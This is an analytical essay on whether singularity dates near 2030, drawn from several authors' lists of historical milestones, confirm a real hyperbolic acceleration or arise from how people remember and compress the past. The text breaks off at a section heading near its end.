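# Whether agreeing singularity dates from different milestone lists are independent evidence

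## How a list of milestones yields a singularity date

In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity at a point where it grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Writers on the long-term future borrowed the word for a moment when change would become too fast for anyone to follow, and a few have tried to date that moment from history alone. An author lists the major turning points of the past, from the first stars or the first human migrations up to the computer, finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking, and extrapolates to the date when the gaps would reach zero. Several of these calculations give dates within about ten years of 2030.

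People disagree about what that agreement shows. Some think the dates agree because change has accelerated along one curve (the *real-law explanation*). Others think they agree because of how people compile, remember, date and fit such lists (the *artefact explanation*).

A *milestone* here is an event or group of events that an author counts as one major turning point and gives a single date. For example, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) groups modern physics, radio, electricity, the automobile and the airplane into one milestone, dated to 1900. A *milestone list* is a dated sequence of milestones, and the *singularity date*, t*, is when the fitted gaps between milestones shrink to zero.

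### From shrinking gaps to a date

Suppose an invented list has milestones in the years 0, 800, 1200, 1400 and 1500. The gaps are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, each half as long as the one before. If the halving continues, the next milestones fall in 1550, 1575 and mid-1587, and before long they arrive every few days. The remaining gaps, 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … years, add up to 100 years, so the milestones get closer and closer to 1600 but never pass it.

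The factor by which each gap is shorter than the one before is the *interval ratio*, α. Here α is 2. For any α above 1, if the last known gap is g, the gaps still to come form a geometric series:

S = g/α + g/α² + g/α³ + …

Multiplying the whole series by α gives back the same series with one extra g at the front, so αS = g + S, and therefore S = g/(α − 1). That is all the time left after the last milestone:

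t* = last milestone + last gap/(α − 1)

For the invented list, the date is 1500 + 100/1 = 1600. With the same last gap, an α of 3 would give 1550 and an α of 1.5 would give 1700. If α is 1, the gaps are all equal, so there is no singularity date.

The milestones fall 1600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before the year 1600, so each is half as far from that endpoint as the one before. Because this ratio is constant, the milestones are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. This is *even logarithmic spacing*. Any list with a constant α has this property when time is measured back from its own t*.

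The end date in the invented list comes from assuming that the ratio between successive gaps stays the same forever. Shrinking gaps alone do not guarantee an end date. Gaps of 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, continuing as 100 divided by each whole number in turn, also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the milestones continue past any given year.

### The hyperbola

The same list looks different when plotted as rates instead of gaps. The rate, in milestones per year, is one divided by the gap to the next milestone, so a gap of 100 years is a rate of 0.01.

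| Milestone | Years to the next milestone | Years left to 1600 | Milestones per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1600 | 1/800 = 2/1600 |
| 800 | 400 | 800 | 1/400 = 2/800 |
| 1200 | 200 | 400 | 1/200 = 2/400 |
| 1400 | 100 | 200 | 1/100 = 2/200 |

In every row the rate is 2 divided by the years left. Written generally, with y for the rate and t for the date,

y = C/(t* − t)

This curve is a hyperbola, and growth that follows it, called *hyperbolic growth*, becomes infinite at the finite date t*. For a perfectly regular list, the constant C depends only on α. If a milestone has d years left to t*, the next one has d/α years left, so the gap between them is d(α − 1)/α. One divided by that gap is α/(α − 1) times 1/d, so C = α/(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 2 and 1.5 when α is 3.

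C has a plain meaning. The wait for the next milestone is always the same fraction, 1/C, of the time that remains. With C = 2, each milestone arrives when half the remaining time has gone. (This depends on attaching each rate to the milestone that opens the gap. If one attaches it to the milestone that closes the gap, C becomes 1/(α − 1), and the invented list gives 1 in place of 2.)

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, the historian Andrey Korotayev works through the case of C = 2 and t* = 2029. The curve then gives about one major planetary shift per century around 1829, one per millennium around the start of the common era, and one per billion years two billion years ago. The rate rises tenfold whenever the time left until t* shrinks to a tenth.

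### The main lists

Real lists are never this regular, so authors fit a curve to the whole list, and their methods differ considerably.

Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 clusters, which he calls *canonical milestones*. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated to 1995. He also uses one divided by the gap between milestones, but as a measure of complexity. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all his milestones are about equally important, so a short gap must mean a large increase in complexity. This is a strong assumption, and he concedes that he left it out of his error estimates.

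Modis then fitted two curves to the milestones. On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is the previous gap divided by about 2.13. The next four gaps are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones arrive within 26 years, by a date Modis put at 2026. He did not believe this forecast. A logistic curve, on which complexity grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, fitted better (a confidence level of 70% against 30%). On that curve, the rate of change peaked around 1990 and milestones are now becoming less frequent, so only the exponential fit yields a singularity date.

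The 2026 figure also depends on where the count begins. Modis's *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) placed the next five milestones of the exponential trend in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Those years match a count from the last milestone, in 1995, whereas the earlier count started from 2000. Adding all the later gaps as well gives a singularity date of about 2021. Modis reported that none of the five milestones had appeared. His newest list, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to the emergence of AI in 2023. He fits a bell-shaped curve to it and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, with no singularity.

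The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One of its charts uses the 2003 version of Modis's canonical milestones. The book dates the singularity to 2045, but according to Korotayev, Kurzweil never formally extrapolated the curve in his charts.

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, did fit for a date. Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, lists 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. He assumes a geometric progression, so that milestone number n falls at

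tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where T is the length of the whole period. On a logarithmic scale, the distance to t* then drops by the same amount at every step, and the points should lie on a straight line. Panov looked for the values of α, T and t* that bring them closest to one and found α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. The shortcut from the invented list gives something else here. Panov's last gap runs from 1830 to 1950, and 1950 + 120/1.67 is about 2022. His list is irregular, and a fit to all nineteen points need not agree with a calculation from the last two.

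*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, begins with a short sequence from computing: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's program-controlled design two centuries later, the work of Gödel, Turing and Zuse about a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps roughly halve. With a last gap of about fifty years, the formula above gives 1990 + 50/1 = 2040, and Schmidhuber expected convergence between 2030 and 2040. He then took 2040 as given and counted back from it in human lifetimes of 80 years. He places the spread of modern humans out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128, and so on by halves down to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10 percent. Because he assumed α = 2 and t* = 2040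 in this longer list, it can show that history fits a 2040 endpoint fairly well, but it can't count as a second measurement of 2040.

| Author | Year | Milestones | Span | Date obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2002 | 28 | Big Bang to 1995 | 2026, on a fit he rejected |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 27, from Modis | first stars to 1995 | none fitted; the book names 2045 |
| Panov | 2005 | 19 | 4 billion years ago to 1950 | 2004 ± 15 |
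| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 11 | about 40,000 years ago to 2000 | 2040, assumed |
| Modis | 2025 | 14 | 700,000 years ago to 2023 | none |

### Where 2029 comes from

The table does not include 2029, the date people now attach to Kurzweil's chart. Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential, and exponential growth has no singularity. It multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it stays finite at every date. If milestones arrive at an exponentially growing rate, the gaps between them shrink roughly like the 100, 50, 33, 25 of the earlier example, and the milestones never converge on a date. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. In the invented list, the rate doubles between 800 and 1200, again by 1400, and again by 1500.

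Part of the confusion may come from Modis plotting his data against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) rather than its date. On that axis, a constant α looks exponential because every step multiplies the rate by the same factor. But each step takes less time than the last, so the same points follow a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time. This is why Modis's "exponential" fit has an end date, while an exponential in calendar time has none.

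Korotayev did the calculation that Kurzweil had not, and first published it as *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He converted the gaps between milestones in the Modis–Kurzweil list into rates, then fitted a curve of the form above to them, letting t* and the exponent vary. The best fit gave a date of 2029, with C close to 2. The same procedure on Panov's list gave 2027, 23 years later than Panov's own figure. The two dates that agree best therefore come from the same analyst applying the same method to two lists.

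### Separate authors and shared errors

Modis compiled his list in Geneva and Panov compiled his in Moscow. Korotayev reports that neither knew of the other's work, so the agreement between their lists can look like independent confirmation.

Suppose two surveyors measure the same field without consulting each other and agree on its length to the centimetre, but both used tapes from a factory whose tapes are all two percent short. Their agreement doesn't show that the length is right, because both measurements contain the same error. It does rule out carelessness by one of them. A third surveyor with another tape from that factory would add very little evidence, while one who paced out the field might add a good deal, even though pacing is much less precise.

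Separately written lists are independent evidence only if whatever could have misled one author would probably not have misled the other. Two authors with no colleagues or books in common can still share a cause of error. Both may take their dates from the same geological timescale through different textbooks. Both lived around 2000 and ended their lists near it. Schmidhuber pointed out in 2006 that the historians behind Kurzweil's sources were all contemporary and so presumably open to a similar bias. He also wondered whether lists like his own merely reflect how people remember the past.

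None of this shows that the dates are wrong, because there could be a real law even if the lists share a source of error. But counting the authors who agree doesn't establish how strong the evidence is. That requires checking, for each possible shared cause of error, whether it could have brought the dates together near 2030 without such a law.

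## The case that the dates confirm one another

Korotayev distrusted both lists when he first saw them. He had many complaints about how Modis and Panov described, chose and dated their milestones, and he wasn't surprised that most historians had similar doubts. He began to take the lists seriously only after fitting one equation to both and getting nearly identical curves. He published the result in 2018 and repeated it in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020).

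### One equation for two lists

The equation is the hyperbola of the previous section with an exponent added:

y = C/(t* − t)^β

Here y is again the number of milestones per year. The exponent β sets how steeply the rate rises as the time left shrinks. When the time left halves, the rate doubles if β is 1, quadruples if β is 2, and rises by about 41 percent if β is 0.5. Korotayev fitted all three constants, C, t* and β, by least squares, taking the values that bring the curve closest to the points.

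Korotayev first had to make some small decisions. He used the chart in Kurzweil's book that was built on Modis's list because he couldn't trace the dates in another of the book's milestone charts, which he found slightly more convincing. When Panov gave a range of dates, Korotayev used the midpoint. Panov's Russian version also ends with an extra event, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which Korotayev used only to measure the gap that begins in 1950.

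| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity date t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the rates that the curve accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit. Neither Modis nor Panov had tried this equation on his list, so neither could have adjusted his dates to suit it.

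The two-year difference between the dates was not what struck Korotayev most. In a footnote he advises against taking such matches too seriously and puts a good deal of the agreement down to coincidence. He was more impressed that both exponents came out so close to 1, because the equation then reduces to the simple hyperbola y = C/(t* − t). The speed at which the rate itself grows is then

dy/dt = C/(t* − t)² = y²/C

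so whenever the rate doubles, its growth becomes four times as fast. Korotayev's claim is that this one rule, with the same constants throughout, describes four billion years of change on Earth, from the first cells to the computer.

Putting the listed dates back into the two equations shows how close the fit is in years. The table includes the largest error in each list.

| List | Gap | Years in the list | Years from the equation |
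|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | Origin of life to first eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2 billion | 2.08 billion |
| Modis–Kurzweil | First mammals to first flowering plants | 71 million | 108 million |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Industrial revolution to modern physics | 125 | 126 |
| Panov | Origin of life to oxygen crisis | 2.5 billion | 2.65 billion |
| Panov | First use of fire to standardized stone tools | 250,000 | 394,000 |
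| Panov | Information revolution to 1991 | 41 | 43 |

Every gap in both lists is within a factor of about 1.6 of the value its equation gives. That is a good fit for a curve with three constants, though looser than you would expect from an R² of 0.999. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, fitted a similar curve to the history of the universe after the Big Bang and got an R² of 0.999996. He conceded that the value was so high because of how he had defined the rate.

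The two values of C are also less alike than they look. Modis has 24 gaps between the origin of life and 1950, and Panov has 18. If the milestones were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each would be about 2.1 times closer to the endpoint than the one before it in Modis's list, and about 2.7 times closer in Panov's. The formula C = α/(α − 1) then gives constants of 1.9 and 1.6. The fitted constants are closer together because the exponent accounts for part of the difference. Four billion years before the endpoint, an exponent of 1.01 instead of 1 makes the expected gap about a quarter longer. Panov divides history into larger pieces than Modis does. This only slightly weakens the case for a shared endpoint, since an author who counts fewer milestones finds a lower rate at every date but can still arrive at the same t*.

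### How far the lists differ

If Modis and Panov had listed the same events with the same dates, the two fits would be one fit done twice. Korotayev therefore compares the lists entry by entry. The Modis–Kurzweil list has 27 milestones and Panov's has 20, counting the one for 1991, so at least seven on the longer list have no counterpart on the shorter one. Only one milestone, the origin of life four billion years ago, has nearly the same name and date in both. Both lists also have a milestone in 1950, but Modis's covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Second World War, while Panov's is the shift of most workers in industrial countries into information and services. Both include the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, but Modis dates it to 430 million years ago and Panov to between 590 and 510 million.

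Korotayev finds the correspondence weakest between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven. Four of the nearest pairings are these:

| Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|
| First primates, asteroid collision, mass extinction: 54.6 million years ago | Dinosaurs die out and mammals take their place: 66 million years ago |
| First hominids: 28.5 million years ago. First orangutan: 16.5 million years ago | Many new kinds of ape appear: 22.5 million years ago |
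| First stone tools, first humans, *Homo erectus*: 2.2 million years ago | First stone tools, *Homo habilis*: 1.8 million years ago |
| Domestication of fire, *Homo heidelbergensis*: 325,000 years ago | Fire, *Homo erectus*: 650,000 years ago |

Some of Modis's entries for this period, such as the first flowering plants 139 million years ago, have no counterpart in Panov's list. Korotayev concludes that the two lists look independent over most of the planet's history. He adds that their bibliographies share no titles.

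"Really independent" seems too strong for the lists he compares. Five of Panov's seven milestones in this stretch involve something that Modis also lists: the end of the dinosaurs, the spread of the apes, the separation of the human line, the first stone tools and the use of fire. Apart from fire, their dates mostly differ by less than 40 percent, which is small on a logarithmic scale. Neither man copied the other, but both chose from much the same famous events, and they differ mainly in how they group and date them.

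### From separate authors to a single law

Korotayev concludes from the agreement between Modis's and Panov's lists that both are rough records of something that really happened. If the regular spacing in Modis's list came only from his taste in events, an author with other tastes would have no reason to find the same spacing. He might find no smooth curve, or a curve with another exponent, or one that ended in 1900 or 2300. Panov didn't know of Modis's list, kept fewer milestones and dated several of them quite differently, yet the same equation fits his list with nearly the same endpoint. An accident in one author's choices can't explain the other's result.

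On this view, the faults that first put Korotayev off matter less. If Modis dates fire far too late, or Panov dates it too early, the error moves one or two points without moving the curve. Panov similarly says that one could safely move any date on his own list by up to 30 percent of its distance from the present. Korotayev also had some reason to expect a hyperbola. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had found that simple hyperbolic equations described biological and social evolution separately, and world population followed one too, with a singularity date of 2027.

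This is a reasonable argument against the curve being an accident of one author's choices. But the inference also assumes that no shared influence, like the surveyors' faulty tapes, was strong enough to produce the curve, and disagreement about particular events doesn't rule one out. If people tend to name more turning points closer to the present, two authors could choose different events and still space them similarly.

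The inference also requires that the lists could easily have given other dates. The agreement between 2027 and 2029 is surprising if a list that follows no law might have given 1700 or 2500, but much less so if almost any list compiled around 2000 gives a date in the next few decades. Korotayev shows that two lists agree, but doesn't test how often lists of arbitrary events would agree equally well.

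The dates also depend on the fitting method. Korotayev's date for Panov's list falls outside the range Panov gave, which ends in 2019. The dates from the two lists therefore agree to within two years under one fitting method, and the uncertainty in either date must be much larger than the difference between them.

Finally, the rate has to measure something in the world. Counting milestones per year treats the Cambrian explosion and the information revolution as equal steps. Korotayev openly accepts this and uses the number of milestones so far as an index of the planet's complexity, with each milestone adding one level. If the steps are not equal, the curve describes how often authors list a milestone, and it is an open question whether anything else follows the same curve.

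### Why Panov expected a regular sequence

Two matching curves are more credible if there is some reason for a curve to exist, and Panov offers several. He treats the history of life and humankind as one continuous process, with civilization as the latest stage of the biosphere. If the same kind of mechanism operates throughout, it makes sense to put the origin of life and the invention of writing in the same sequence.

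Panov then proposes that this process is scale-invariant, meaning that any part of the sequence looks like any other when shrunk or stretched. The last few thousand years would be a small copy of the last few hundred million. A geometric progression has this property. He calls the straight line it makes on a logarithmic plot an "attractor", a path that evolution follows with fairly small deviations.

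Panov takes his proposed cause from Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist and global historian. In Snooks's theory, genetic and technological change both build on themselves, because the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next. Such a mechanism could well produce acceleration. But Panov admits that the theory is not quantitative, so it gives no reason to expect a hyperbola specifically, or an endpoint this century.

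Panov also points to earlier estimates of the interval ratio. Snooks proposed a factor of 3 in 1996, and the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed 2.5 to 3 for the human part of the sequence. Panov's own figure is 2.67. The historian Igor Diakonov wrote in 1994 that history was accelerating toward a singularity in the near future. But Panov took his milestones for human history from the periods that Diakonov and Kapitza had drawn up, so his agreement with them on that part of the sequence is not fully independent. He says that no exact method exists for selecting the events, and he offers the list as a hypothesis.

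A real law should hold beyond the points used to find it, and Panov tested his on an earlier period. Multiplying his first gap of 2.5 billion years by 2.67 gives 6.7 billion years for the stage before it, the chemical evolution that led to life. A fit to the whole line gives about 5.5 billion. On Earth that stage took less than 0.2 billion years. Panov kept the law and suggested that the chemistry had begun on planets around much older stars, from which life later reached Earth. This is possible, and he offers a testable prediction that life elsewhere in the Galaxy should have the same chemical basis as life here. A sceptic could just as well say that the law failed the first time anyone applied it to a period outside the list. Panov calls his formula a description rather than a theory and warns against using it for serious predictions about the far future or the very distant past.

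### The same date, opposite forecasts

Korotayev reads t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slowly falls. He does not expect the pace that the Modis–Kurzweil equation gives if taken literally, which is a milestone about every five years in 2019 and every six months in 2028. His model is world population, which followed a hyperbola for centuries and left it in the early 1970s, some fifty years before the curve would have become infinite. He thinks development as a whole has passed a similar inflection point, and cites several studies that find technological and economic growth slowing over recent decades.

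Modis had already inferred a slowdown in a different way, using the logistic curve, which he preferred to the exponential one. Panov wrote that people now live near the end of a four-billion-year cycle of evolution, and according to Korotayev he soon began studying the slowing of scientific and technological growth. David LePoire points out that progress can continue during a slowdown. On a logistic curve, half of all discoveries are still to come when the pace is greatest.

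Kurzweil expects an enormous further acceleration. The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan also expected one, and believed that three separate calculations agreed on a date around the middle of the century. In his account, the speed of evolution then tends to infinity, in a transition more profound than the invention of agriculture or the rise of modern society.

Forecasts of a slowdown and forecasts of an explosion rely on the same kind of list, and those lists end in the 1990s. If the agreement between the lists is good evidence, it shows that change accelerated along a hyperbola up to then. It can't show which forecast is right, because the two differ only about what comes after the last milestone. An uneventful 2029 would be a serious problem for anyone who takes the equation literally, but not for Korotayev, who treats the date as a property of a trend that has already ended.

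The lists, however, give Korotayev's reading little support. The last gap in each list begins in 1950 and runs well past the early 1970s, yet its length is close to what the hyperbola gives. The gap is 45 years in Modis's list, where the hyperbola gives 39, and 41 years in Panov's, where it gives 43. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown comes from population and economic data.

In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev give a probability close to one that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at a human level, will arrive between 2027 and 2029. Their reason is that these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a fundamental change in how humanity evolves, over a period of 15 to 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, in which Korotayev warned against giving much weight to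 matching dates and argued that the acceleration behind them was already over.

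## The case that memory and perception produce the pattern

Two of the clearest statements of the artefact explanation come from people who compiled milestone lists. Schmidhuber ended the paper containing his list by asking whether the acceleration was only a by-product of how people remember, and Modis later raised the same doubt about his own list. They suggest that turning points could seem to come closer together toward the present even if important events had always happened at the same rate.

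### Schmidhuber's doubts about his own list

Schmidhuber fixed the dates in his longer list by formula and then looked for events to match them. Sixty-four 80-year lifetimes before 2040 is about 3100 BC, where he places writing and the first high civilizations. Thirty-two lifetimes is about 520 BC, the time of the ancient Greeks, and sixteen is about AD 760, where he puts the invention of printing in China.

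These matches are less impressive than they look because an allowance of 10 percent is generous. Each date is twice as far from 2040 as the next. A band from 10 percent below a date's distance from 2040 to 10 percent above it spans a factor of 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, which is ln 1.22/ln 2, or 29 percent, of the logarithmic spacing between dates. An event placed at random on the logarithmic scale therefore has a 29 percent chance of matching one of the dates. If an author can choose among ten suitable events around each date, at least one will match that date about 97 percent of the time, and all eleven dates will have a match about 70 percent of the time.

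Some entries also fall well outside the allowance. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, includes both the Mongol Empire and the Reformation. Schmidhuber himself dates the Reformation to around 1516, which is 18 percent closer to 2040 than 1400 is.

Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2006) keeps the same dates but changes some of the events assigned to them. The entry for one lifetime before 2040 now includes the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers, and the entry for half a lifetime includes the disarmament that followed the Cold War. History evidently has enough major events to fill a scale like this in more than one way.

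Schmidhuber also warns that his wishes might have led him to notice patterns that suited them and overlook others. He was born in 1963, badly wanted to witness the convergence, and did not expect to live long past 2040.

Schmidhuber then imagines a historian in 1525 who might have listed printing in Europe around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. The gaps halve, so the formula for the singularity date gives 1516 + 24 = 1540. Schmidhuber cites nobody who made this forecast, but his own 2006 list puts in a single entry all three events, which could have looked like separate turning points in 1525.

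### How equal space produces a hyperbola

Schmidhuber proposes a general rule for individual memories and societies' history books. Under this rule, people divide the past into adjacent periods, each twice as long as the one after it, and give every period the same amount of space. For example, the period from 320 to 160 years ago would get about as much space as the period from 640 to 320 years ago.

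Suppose each doubling has room for m milestones. The period from x to 2x years ago lasts x years, so it contains on average m/x milestones per year. The period from 2x to 4x years ago also has m milestones, but spread over 2x years, so the rate there is half as high. The rate is thus inversely proportional to the distance from the present. If N is the year in which someone compiles the list, an event at date t lies N − t years back, and

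y = c/(N − t)

where c is m/ln 2. This is the hyperbola from the earlier sections with an exponent of exactly 1 and with the year of compilation in place of t*. The derivation never used the rate at which events really happened.

Suppose history is steady, with one important event every year for 100,000 years, and a compiler working in the year 2000 keeps three events for every tenfold step back in time.

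| Years before 2000 | Events that happened | Events kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 3 | 1 in 30 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 3 | 1 in 300 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 3 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 3 | 1 in 30,000 |

If the compiler spreads the three evenly on the logarithmic scale, the milestones fall 100,000, 46,000, 22,000 and 10,000 years before 2000, then 4,600, 2,200 and 1,000 years before it, and so on down to 22 and 10. The gaps shrink from 54,000 years to 12. The interval ratio is the cube root of 10, about 2.15, and the formula gives a singularity date of 1990 + 12/1.15, which is 2000 to within rounding. A compiler who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. With real choices, the gaps would scatter around these values.

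The ratio in this example is almost the same as the 2.13 Modis found. From the origin of life to 1950, Modis's list has about three gaps for every tenfold step back from 2000, and Panov's has a little over two. So the memory explanation can reproduce both lists if Modis kept about three milestones per step and Panov slightly fewer. That doesn't show that either of them chose events this way.

Schmidhuber mentions a second rule, under which the memory space for everything older than n years is proportional to 1/n. The two rules give very different lists, though he calls them similar. Under the second, halving the age doubles the number of older milestones. A list with one milestone by four billion years ago would have two by two billion years ago, four by one billion, and forty million by a century ago. The rate would follow 1/x², an exponent of 2, which Korotayev's fits rule out. So the memory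 explanation works for these lists only if people give equal space to each doubling, or something close to it.

### What experiments on memory support

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference a person can notice between two weights is a roughly constant fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 103 would need a difference of about 30 grams at one kilogram. Gustav Fechner inferred that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so a perceived difference depends on the ratio between two quantities. If this *Weber–Fechner law* applies to how people perceive the past, events 10 and 20 years ago seem as far apart as events 10,000 and 20,000 years ago. A compiler who wanted milestones to feel evenly spread would then space them evenly on a logarithmic scale without meaning to.

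Several lines of research find something like this in how people experience time. When participants judge how long ago an item appeared, their answers over long intervals support logarithmic compression. Howard (2017), in *Memory as perception of the past*, compares memory to vision, which is sharpest at the centre of the gaze and blurs toward the edges. He describes "time cells", neurons that respond to events that happened a particular time ago, with less precision for older events.

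Kreinovich, of the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that a power law describes subjective time reasonably well but a logarithm describes it better. If perceived distance grew with the square root of elapsed time x, milestones that seem evenly spaced would occur at a rate proportional to 1/√x, which is an exponent of 0.5. A logarithm gives an exponent of 1, which is almost exactly what Korotayev found.

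Two compilers may not need similar lives to share a bias of this kind. *Perception of Time* (Bruss, 2009) offers a probabilistic model in which long stretches of time thin out logarithmically, and proves that such a model can consistently give people with completely different lives the same perception of time. The model doesn't require everyone to feel time thinning out, although Bruss thinks most people do.

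All of this concerns time that people have lived through, whereas the milestone lists include events as old as the Cambrian explosion. Modis and Panov took their early dates from books, so the memory explanation works only if the textbooks, or the compilers reading them, also compress the past in a similar way. Schmidhuber says that his milestones are the subjects of the major chapters in history books, but gives no count of chapters or pages, though one would be fairly easy to make. If histories gave equal space to each doubling of time before the present, the chapters on the last century, the century before it, the two centuries before that, and so on would all be about the same length. Until someone checks, the step from individual memory to milestone lists is plausible but has little direct support.

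### Modis on forgetting

Modis reached a similar doubt after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his milestone list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was. He wrote that people are naturally more aware of recent events and that fewer old ones stand out in collective memory, which "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones." On that view, the apparent approach to a singularity has nothing to do with 2045 or any other year. He published the passage in a 2012 book on the singularity, over what he calls the editor's vehement objections, and reprinted it in 2025.

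He now thinks this is partly true but gives three reasons not to accept all of it. People would probably remember a handful of the most important events even after 700,000 years. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and he considers that period too short for people to have forgotten its greatest events. Finally, people recognised the Internet and AI as milestones at once and saw the importance of nuclear energy before it existed, so he doubts that recent decades contain major milestones nobody has noticed.

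The point that milestones are recognised instantly addresses the concern that recent ones are overlooked, which would make recent history look too slow. The memory explanation predicts the opposite error, that people will list too many recent events. Instant recognition does not rule this out, since the person who nominated Facebook also recognised it at once. Schmidhuber notes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

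Modis's argument from the last six milestones has more force, but it supports his forecasts rather than the long acceleration. He says that everything before the Renaissance follows a plain exponential and hardly affects his fitted curve, and the memory explanation is meant to account for that long exponential. People can also stop counting an event separately without forgetting it. Modis's Renaissance milestone already groups the printing press with other events, much as Schmidhuber's list combines the three turning points of the historian in 1525. Modis also sorts his dates into bins that widen geometrically with age, which makes such merging more likely.

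His claim that the greatest events survive is harder to assess, because the only record of an event's importance is what people now consider important. Photosynthesis evolved in the two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells with a nucleus, but the Modis–Kurzweil list has no separate milestone in that interval. A similarly large change in the past thousand years would surely have its own entry.

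### Widdowson on perspective

Widdowson's chapter "The 21st Century Singularity: The Role of Perspective and Perception" (2020) uses the observer's viewpoint differently. According to Harper's *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020), a review of the volume containing the chapter, Widdowson reconciles Modis's data with Panov's, and Panov's model with Korotayev's, and concludes that history is a series of logistic curves within one larger logistic curve. Each smaller curve grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off while a successor takes over.

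On this account, the acceleration is real. Growth on a logistic curve speeds up until the midpoint, so someone living before then could easily extend the trend to a singularity that will never come. The observer's position then distorts the forecast but leaves the record of the past largely intact. Someone who counts each small curve as a stage will list more milestones than someone who counts only the large ones, even when both describe the same history. That could be why Modis's list is longer than Panov's.

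### Korotayev's reply

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) devotes a chapter to the Weber–Fechner objection. He grants that the effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that the pattern in the Panov and Modis–Kurzweil lists is due "first of all" to a real hyperbolic acceleration of evolution on Earth. That wording leaves room for perception to play a smaller part.

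Harper thinks the chapter clearly shows that the pattern is real. The volume's editors, Korotayev and LePoire, are more reserved. In *The Singularity in Big History*, they acknowledge that human perception puts the reality of the trends in question, and respond only that the trend seems to help people understand very long time scales, which a false pattern could also do.

Korotayev has good reason to reject the idea that change has been steady. Perception can influence which events an author picks, but geologists date the Cambrian explosion from rocks, so memory doesn't affect its date. Some of the technological acceleration is also too large to be an illusion. Toolmakers produced much the same stone hand axe for over a million years, while the last two centuries brought railways, antibiotics and computers.

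However, the memory explanation doesn't depend on change being steady. The rate of milestones in a list is the real rate of important events multiplied by the share of those events that the author includes. If the real rate is proportional to 1/x^b and the share to 1/x^a, where x is the distance into the past, the rate in the list will be proportional to 1/x^(a + b).

| Real rate of important events | Share that the author includes | Exponent in the list |
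|---|---|---|
| the same throughout | proportional to 1/x | 1 |
| proportional to 1/√x | proportional to 1/√x | 1 |
| proportional to 1/x | the same throughout | 1 |
| proportional to 1/x | proportional to 1/x | 2 |

Korotayev's fitted exponents are consistent with any of the first three rows, because a fit to a list gives only the sum of a and b. The row with an exponent of 2 is awkward for him, because if real change were hyperbolic and compilers also compressed the past, the exponent should come out well above 1. Real acceleration can explain an exponent of 1 only if Modis and Panov included nearly the same share of important events from every period over four billion years. That is hard to believe, because authors readily merge older events and recent fossils survive better than old ones.

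Someone who thinks the law is real could say that the compilers looked for every change above a fixed level of importance and may have found them all. The share of such changes they listed would then be constant over time, and the exponent would describe history itself. Modis did try to include only the most important events. But nobody has a scale of importance for checking whether the level stayed fixed from the first cells to the Internet.

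The agreement between the two lists can't decide between these explanations, because Schmidhuber and Modis were describing a habit that nearly everyone shares.

Measuring how much of the acceleration is real would require data that no author selected for its importance. Korotayev's main candidate is world population. Harper reports that Snooks, whom Panov credits as a predecessor in applying scale invariance to history, argues from detailed empirical analysis that the long trend in history is exponential rather than hyperbolic. An exponential trend would still be a real acceleration, but it would have no singularity date for the lists to agree on.

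## Whether the lists share sources

If two authors took their dates from the same books, that would largely explain why the dates agree. Most of these authors said which books they used, so readers can check for shared sources. A borrowed date can usually be traced through a bibliography, unlike a habit of memory.

### One collection behind two charts

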